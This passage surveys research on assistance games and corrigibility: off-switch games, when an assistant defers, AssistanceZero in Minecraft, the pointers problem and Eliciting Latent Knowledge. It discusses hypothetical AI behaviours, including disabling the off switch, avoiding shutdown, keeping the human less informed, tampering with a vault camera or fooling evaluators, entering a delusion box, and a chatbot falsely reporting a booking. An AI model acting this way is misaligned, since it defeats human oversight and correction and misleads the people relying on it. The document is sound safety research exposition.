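In the original off-switch game, the assistant can always leave the decision to the human because she knows everything it knows. Garber and colleagues generalise this result by calling a player's observation redundant if it gives no information about the state beyond what the other player's observation gives. If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits for the human's decision. If the human's is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. So a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can make the decision alone, even if neither knows the full state.

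If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it has, it could always wait, and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the most anyone could earn in this game. If she could tell it her version instead, it could decide alone, and the pair would again earn 2. The shared payoff is therefore no reason to prefer either arrangement, although she can stop the assistant only in the first.

### When better information means less waiting

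Since the assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything that it knows, giving her more information might seem bound to make it defer more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant of the file game. There are now three equally likely versions of her system and two equally likely types of code:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
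| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. When the assistant has type A, waiting is worth 1, because she allows the code only on 2.0, where it earns 3, while running the code at once is worth 2/3. Waiting is also better with type B, so the assistant always waits, and the pair earns 1 on average.

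If she can see the full number, she still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but she now agrees on 1.1, because type B works there and the average is +1/2. This makes her a worse judge of type A, which fails on 1.1. With type A, waiting is now worth 1/3 and running it is worth 2/3, so the assistant runs type A without asking and waits only with type B. The pair earns 4/3. Better information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but here the pair can reach the higher payoff only if the assistant consults her less.

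Giving the assistant less information can also reduce deference. In another example, the assistant fixes bugs for someone who may be a novice or an expert, and it should ask her first when there are few bugs or some, but not when there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it stops asking in both cases. A limited message channel can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant has three possible observations and always waits if it can send no messages. If it can send one of two messages, it acts alone on one of the observations, and the game can be built to make that observation as common as one likes. With three messages, it can tell her everything it observes, and it always waits again.

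The players' coordination does not explain the result in either file game. A human who knows the assistant's policy learns something from being asked, but in both games she would give the same answers if she learned nothing from it. Garber and colleagues also study, in general, a human who learns nothing from being asked. They find that more information can then lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

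### Her interest and her judgement

In the file game, the assistant runs legacy code on version 1.0 even though the human would have refused if it had asked. It does so because the payoff depends on the version and the code, not on whether she agreed. Her judgement matters only as information about the state, and with legacy code that information is misleading.

Suppose instead that the payoff for running code were her estimate of its value given only her version, which is −1 if she has 1.0 and 2 if she has 2.0. An assistant with legacy code would then get 1/2 on average from running it and 1 from waiting, because she would stop the code whenever her estimate was negative. The same holds for modern code, so this assistant always waits. Her payoff from what actually happens to her files is then 1 instead of 7/4. An assistant rewarded according to her estimate would also gain from making the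 code look better than it is, as in RLHF.

A person may also mind when an assistant acts without asking, whatever the outcome. A reward in an assistance game can express this because it may depend on the players' actions. If she loses c whenever code runs without her permission, the best pair in the file game earns 7/4 − c/2. Once c exceeds 1, the assistant does better by switching itself off when it sees legacy code, which earns 5/4, but it still doesn't ask her. It always waits only if she also loses c when it switches itself off without asking, and c exceeds 3/2.

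Garber and colleagues raise the related concern that the payoff the players act to maximise in their model may leave out some of what the human wants, since reward functions cannot express every preference. An assistant that avoids shutdown to increase that payoff could harm her even though its policy is optimal.

### What the model leaves out

Garber and colleagues assume that the players interact once, that there is no penalty for asking, that the human is rational and that both know the rules of the game. With modern code, waiting is worth 2.5 and acting at once is worth 0, so the assistant would stop asking if the penalty for a question were more than 2.5. Over several rounds, it may have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it might then disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere, and decide afterwards whether to act. Garber and colleagues prove by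 example that deference can fall, but they don't know how often games like theirs occur in practice.

Both off-switch models also assume that the assistant models the human correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases where a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the order example, an assistant whose hypotheses all give the order a positive value has nothing to learn from her refusal and no reason to wait for it. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works, rather than on the whole prior and reward model being correct.

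### Paying for deference itself

One reply is to reward waiting directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant separate payoffs, in descending order of weight, for deferring, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. ("Corrigible" means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off.) The first payoff is +1 for waiting and −1 for either acting alone or switching itself off, so the assistant can't avoid the penalty by switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the file game, the task payoffs of two outcomes differ by at most 10, and waiting scores 2 more than the alternatives on the first payoff, so a weight above 5 on deference is enough if the task has a weight of 1.

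Nayebi proves that every optimal policy of this assistant waits, whatever either player knows and even if the human makes mistakes, so the effects that Garber and colleagues found disappear. In the file game, always waiting lowers the average payoff by 3/4 if the assistant can't describe the code. If it can describe the code, its payoff for the task gives it a reason to tell her truthfully which kind of code it has, and she gets the full payoff of 2.

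The drawback is that the assistant no longer simply shares her payoff. It defers whether or not deferring is good for her, so the car would defer to the toddler. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible without benefiting the human, and can benefit her without being corrigible. His guarantee that she does not lose on average needs two further assumptions. The first, which a toddler does not meet, is that she switches the assistant off whenever she expects this to be better, given what she has seen. The second is that shutting down is not itself harmful on average.

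*The Oversight Game* (2025) also leaves out uncertainty about the human's preferences and studies when a person with limited capacity for oversight should use that capacity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays closer to the assistance game. It adds a shutdown command to what the human communicates and requires the assistant neither to block a shutdown nor to cause one.

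### Deference through better inference

Other work keeps the shared payoff and changes how the assistant interprets the human. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third, then the robot adds the fourth. She wants either both of these blocks at the side of the stack, or one at the side and one on top.

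A robot that assumes the human acts as if she were alone can become impossible to correct. When she places a block at the side, it reasons that someone who wanted the first shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. If its prior probability for the first shape was b, its updated probability is 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so it puts the last block on top. If she starts with the top instead, it puts the last block at the side. It builds the second shape whichever move she makes.

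Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the human chooses her move to influence it. If she wants the second shape, she can place her block on top and let the robot add the one at the side, without losing any reward. A block at the side therefore signals the first shape, and a robot that reads it this way builds what she wants, whatever it believed before. They prove that this approach gives an optimal policy pair whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward. The proof covers the limit of perfect rationality, and their robot fully observes her action and the state.

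This robot is corrigible in the sense that the human's goal decides the outcome, but it never has to ask her permission. If she could signal her version this way in the file game, the assistant would know everything she knows, so it would choose correctly every time and, by the redundancy result, never need to wait for her.

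## Who writes down the states and the reward in a built system

The robot that completes a four-block shape starts with a list of places where a block can go and a list of shapes its partner may want. Every assistance game starts with a set of states S and a set of reward parameters Θ like these, along with a prior. In a built system, an engineer has to write them down or choose the data from which a program learns them.

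*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists three things programmers must specify if a system is to learn a utility function over world states: a type of world state, a prior over utility functions, and a model that relates utility functions to what the system observes. In an assistance game these are S, the prior on Θ, and the human's policy. Given all three, defining the ideal agent is straightforward, and Taylor and colleagues think most of the remaining research lies in specifying them.

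### A house as the reward parameter

Laidlaw and colleagues specified the states, the actions and the reward parameter θ for a game in which a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, and theirs has more than 10^400. The state is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, plus the players' positions and supplies. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can wait, move, place a block or break one, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, though most of them are impossible at any given moment. θ is a second grid that shows the finished house, and only the human can see it.

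The reward uses the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the present grid into the goal. Each step earns the amount by which the distance falls,

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

so a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its text gives these values.) Both players receive the reward, whoever placed the block. If there is no discounting, the intermediate distances cancel when the steps are added up, and the total for a session is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end.

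The prior comes from Minecraft houses that people had built for another research project. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down the ones that were too large and set some aside to test the assistant on houses it had never seen.

### Planning without the goal

The first training method was PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The resulting assistant did not help at all. Placing a block in an empty cell earns 1 if the block belongs there and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the probability that it belongs is p, the placement is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. Early in training almost every guess is wrong, so the assistant mainly learns to build nothing.

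Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it places, which makes the signal less noisy. This helped slightly, but they warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the human's goal, θ, from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on θ, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict the human's actions and θ. For every cell, the network gives a probability for each block type in the finished house.

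The search then simulates many possible futures. In each one, the program picks a promising move for the assistant, draws a human action from the network's predictions, works out the new grid, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × p(θ | h′)

Here h′ is the history including the human's simulated action, because her action is evidence about θ. When the simulation reaches a position the search has not visited, the network estimates the value of everything after it. The program averages these results for each available move and favours the moves it has simulated most often.

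The chess program that lost on purpose used one model to predict its evidence and another, inconsistent model to interpret it. AssistanceZero learns to predict the human's actions and to infer her goal from the same simulated games, in which the training program has access to the true θ. The two predictions should therefore be roughly consistent, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

### The simulated human and the real one

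The simulated games need a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using recordings of five people who built houses over 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as assistant. Two of the models, one that approximated a Boltzmann-rational builder and one that chose its moves with AlphaZero, predicted people's next actions poorly and built much faster than people did. After ten minutes, the AlphaZero builder had finished its houses, while real people had completed 80% of theirs. A model that imitated the recordings predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it had completed only 41% in the same time. A hybrid, which searches for rewarding moves but prefers those that are likely under the imitation model, reached 75% and predicted actions almost as well. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising builders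 did worst when paired with other human models, so Laidlaw and colleagues used the hybrid for their main comparison.

They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built like current language-model products. One learned to predict what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, as a code-completion tool does. The other started from the same predictor and then learned to imitate the experienced player, as in supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF. They did not test RLHF itself, because evaluators would have had to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

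| Simulated human | Assistant | Goal completed | Human's placements and breakages | Share of the goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | none | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitation model | best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation model | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Hybrid | none | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Hybrid | next-action predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
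| Hybrid | supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Hybrid | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero got the same result with the imitation model when the search was turned off after training, so its gain over PPO comes from training with the search, not from extra computation during play.

Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the fine-tuned assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer placements and breakages with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a participant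 broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others of the same kind.

### What the Minecraft reward leaves out

The reward in this game is state-based because the simulator stores every block and the training program can count them. Training used neither the helpfulness ratings nor the number of blocks the human had to place, although the latter is one of the paper's main measures of success. An assistant that does part of the work reduces that number as a side effect of finishing sooner.

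The researchers also chose the participants' goals. They assigned each person a house and displayed it as a transparent blueprint, so the study tests whether an assistant can infer a goal that a person has been given. Θ could not describe some preferences people have about building. No θ represents a player who would be equally happy with an oak door or a birch one, because every goal grid contains one of them and the player loses a point for building the other. No θ represents someone who enjoys laying the blocks herself either, since the reward is the same if the assistant lays them all.

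Theorists sometimes leave out the world state. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the two players' actions and θ. They measure success in the repeated game by regret, the gap between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Even a small game has a huge number of such pairs, because the human's policy specifies an action for each θ and the assistant's specifies a reply to each of her actions. With ten possible values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion.

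Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning rules for both players that guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or as √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Their result depends on two assumptions about the reward. First, θ can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play, so the assistant cannot affect it, for example by turning someone into a conspiracy theorist. They prove that if earlier rounds can affect θ, there are fundamental limits on what the players can learn. Second, the assistant sees the reward it earned after every round, which is not allowed in CIRL. In a deployed system, something would have to supply that reward.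 If it came from the human's ratings, the guarantee would cover only her ratings.

### A wish without a state

In Minecraft the goal and the state are both grids of blocks, so comparing them requires only counting. *The Pointers Problem*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that human values are not defined in the assistant's terms. Wentworth models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world. Most variables in that model, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, so she must infer them from her senses. Her utility depends on their true values and not on her estimates, so she can care about the happiness of people she will never meet. But the variables belong to her model and may correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

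The trouble arises with ordinary objects too. Ana wants the yellow rose her grandmother planted to be alive. Like many garden roses, it is really two plants, a yellow variety grafted onto the roots of a hardier rose. The assistant's state records separately whether the top and the roots are alive. One winter, frost kills the top but spares the roots, which will send up shoots with small red flowers. Ana's wish doesn't determine the value of this state, because she thinks of the rose as a single plant that is either alive or dead.

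Wentworth describes this dilemma in general terms. If the assistant plans with the human's model, it can make wrong predictions, such as that the new shoots will flower yellow. If it plans with its own model, the variable the human cares about may be undefined. The designer cannot solve this by improving the assistant's model, because the human's model is the one that fits poorly.

At least three translations of "the rose is alive" match everything Ana has said and done so far. The phrase could refer to the yellow top, to the roots, or to what she would say if she looked out of the window. Suppose that a living rose is worth 10 to her. The assistant can graft on a cutting it took from the yellow top in autumn, which costs 3. It can let the red shoots grow, which costs nothing. Or it can dig up the bush and replace it with a silk one with yellow flowers, which costs 1.

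| Assistant's choice | "Alive" means the yellow top | "Alive" means the roots | "Alive" means that Ana would say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft the cutting | **7** | 7 | 7 |
| Let the shoots grow | 0 | **10** | 0 |
| Plant a silk bush | −1 | −1 | **9** |

Each translation leads to a different best choice, and the years in which the whole plant was healthy give the assistant no evidence for preferring one. The reward in the right-hand column depends on appearances, although the wish was about the plant. The reward's form doesn't show this, because it is still a function of the state, since the assistant's model can predict what Ana would say in any state.

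### Why learning may favour appearances

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine how a learner might arrive at that right-hand column in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. In their scenario, an AI system operates the locks and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. A predictor generates the video that the vault's camera would record under each plan, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the video doesn't show it.

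Their proposal is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal computation. The training questions concern simple scenes where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters do equally well on them:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For instance, the predictor may represent what is at each position in space, while the human thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the position that holds the diamond and reports which of her categories it falls under.
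- The **human simulator** ignores everything in the predictor except the video and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In a scene with undetectable tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Relying on the human simulator therefore leaves the planner's incentive to tamper unchanged. Ordinary RLHF has the same error because it learns G_obs, the return as it looks to the evaluator.

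Mistakes in the training answers further favor the human simulator, because it predicts them and the direct translator does not. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a probability of 0.1 for the human simulator and 0.9 for the direct translator. It assumes that people's answers match the direct translator's 99% of the time and the human simulator's every time. After 100 correct answers, it gives the human simulator a probability of about 0.23. If one of the 100 is instead a mistake that the human simulator predicts, that probability is about 0.97.

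Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they count a method as failing if it learns the human simulator in even one plausible situation. They do not claim that training usually produces the human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural thing to learn, since the predictor already models what is going on.

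One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest was to reward reporters that are sensitive to hidden facts. The Center's *ELK prize results* explains that two worlds can produce the same video although a thief has taken the diamond in only one of them. The human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, has to give the same answers in both. But a reporter can be sensitive to hidden facts without answering truthfully, as it would be if its answers changed with the voltage on some wire.

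Asking people to judge plans instead of videos does not avoid the problem either. Wentworth objects that people cannot foresee all of a plan's effects, and that some plans may not fit their picture of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern one.

### Features, shared concepts and uncertainty

Taylor and colleagues suggest replacing the full state with a short list of learned features, φ(s). Their example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. A person first puts one there while the system watches, and the state that the system infers becomes the goal state G. The utility of any other state is then

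U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖²,

so a state scores better the closer its features are to those of G. They propose to choose features that help to predict future observations. A photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera looks like the real thing now, but the views would differ if the camera moved, so the features of the two states should differ as well.

This version fails if the system can enter a delusion box. Once it has plugged its sensors into a simulation, all its future observations can be the same as they would be with a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest, as an idea to explore rather than a solution, that the features might also have to change slowly. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so its features would be far from those of G, and slow features couldn't jump to G in one step. But the speed limit would need to be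 loose enough for a real sandwich to arrive, and a simulation that took over the sensors gradually might also stay within it.

Features of this kind would help with the silk bush, which never drops a petal, but they would not settle whether Ana's word refers to the top or the roots, because good features would record both.

Another reply is that many human concepts correspond to patterns that any good model of the world would contain. Wentworth accepts this for trees, because examining one tree tells you something about others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that. For such concepts a shared representation may exist, and the translation problem is then to find it. Lang and Forré express a similar hope when they suggest that a pretrained model's internal features could stand in for an evaluator's own. This approach does not help a person who cares about ghosts, and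 it helps Ana only after somebody has noticed that "my rose" covers two plants.

In an assistance game, the designer can also include several translations in Θ and leave the assistant unsure which is right. Let b be the probability that Ana means the roots and c the probability that she means what she would say. Grafting is worth 7 for certain, letting the shoots grow is worth 10b, and planting the silk bush is worth 10c − 1. The assistant grafts unless b is above 0.7 or c is above 0.8. If all three translations are equally likely, the alternatives are worth only 3.3 and 2.3. If the designer had included only the right-hand column, the assistant would have planted the silk bush every time.

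This works only if the designer thinks of the translations that matter. The prior also matters more than usual, because evidence from healthy years cannot change it. The assistant could instead explain grafting to Ana and ask which she meant, which would probably be best here. But she may have to decide for the first time whether a plant with the roots of her grandmother's rose and red flowers is still her grandmother's rose, rather than report a θ she already knew, and the assistant's explanation could influence her decision.

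### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chatbot through an assistance game. The messages are the actions, and the state is the conversation so far. θ is a task description drawn from a large collection. One language model is given the description and plays the human, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of test cases, some of them hidden from the human. Laidlaw and colleagues expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because it plans over several turns without being given θ, and to gain less by fooling the user, because the judge is given θ.

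*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants in a setting with much the same structure. A language model reads real conversations between people and chatbots and summarises what each user was trying to achieve. A simulated user receives the summary and talks to the assistant, which sees only the messages, and a judge that knows the goal evaluates the result. The language model therefore writes θ, and the reward can include only the wishes that the original user's messages revealed.

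The simulated user could also supply the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that assess each of the assistant's replies in the first person. The paper uses them to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters and compares several sources of reward, including a separate judge. An assistant that learned from the simulated user's assessments would be maximising a perception-based reward, since the simulated user can assess only what it reads.

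A judge that knows the task is better placed than the user to evaluate the result, but if the state is only the conversation, the judge has no more information about the world than she does. When the chatbot claimed to have booked a ticket after the booking tool had returned an error, a judge given only the messages would have had no reason to doubt the claim. The designer has to include the tool's output in the state, and ideally the airline's passenger list too. Programming is easier, because the code is part of the conversation and the training program can run it. Someone still has to write the tests, though, and the reward won't reflect a user's preference for readable code unless one of them measures readability.
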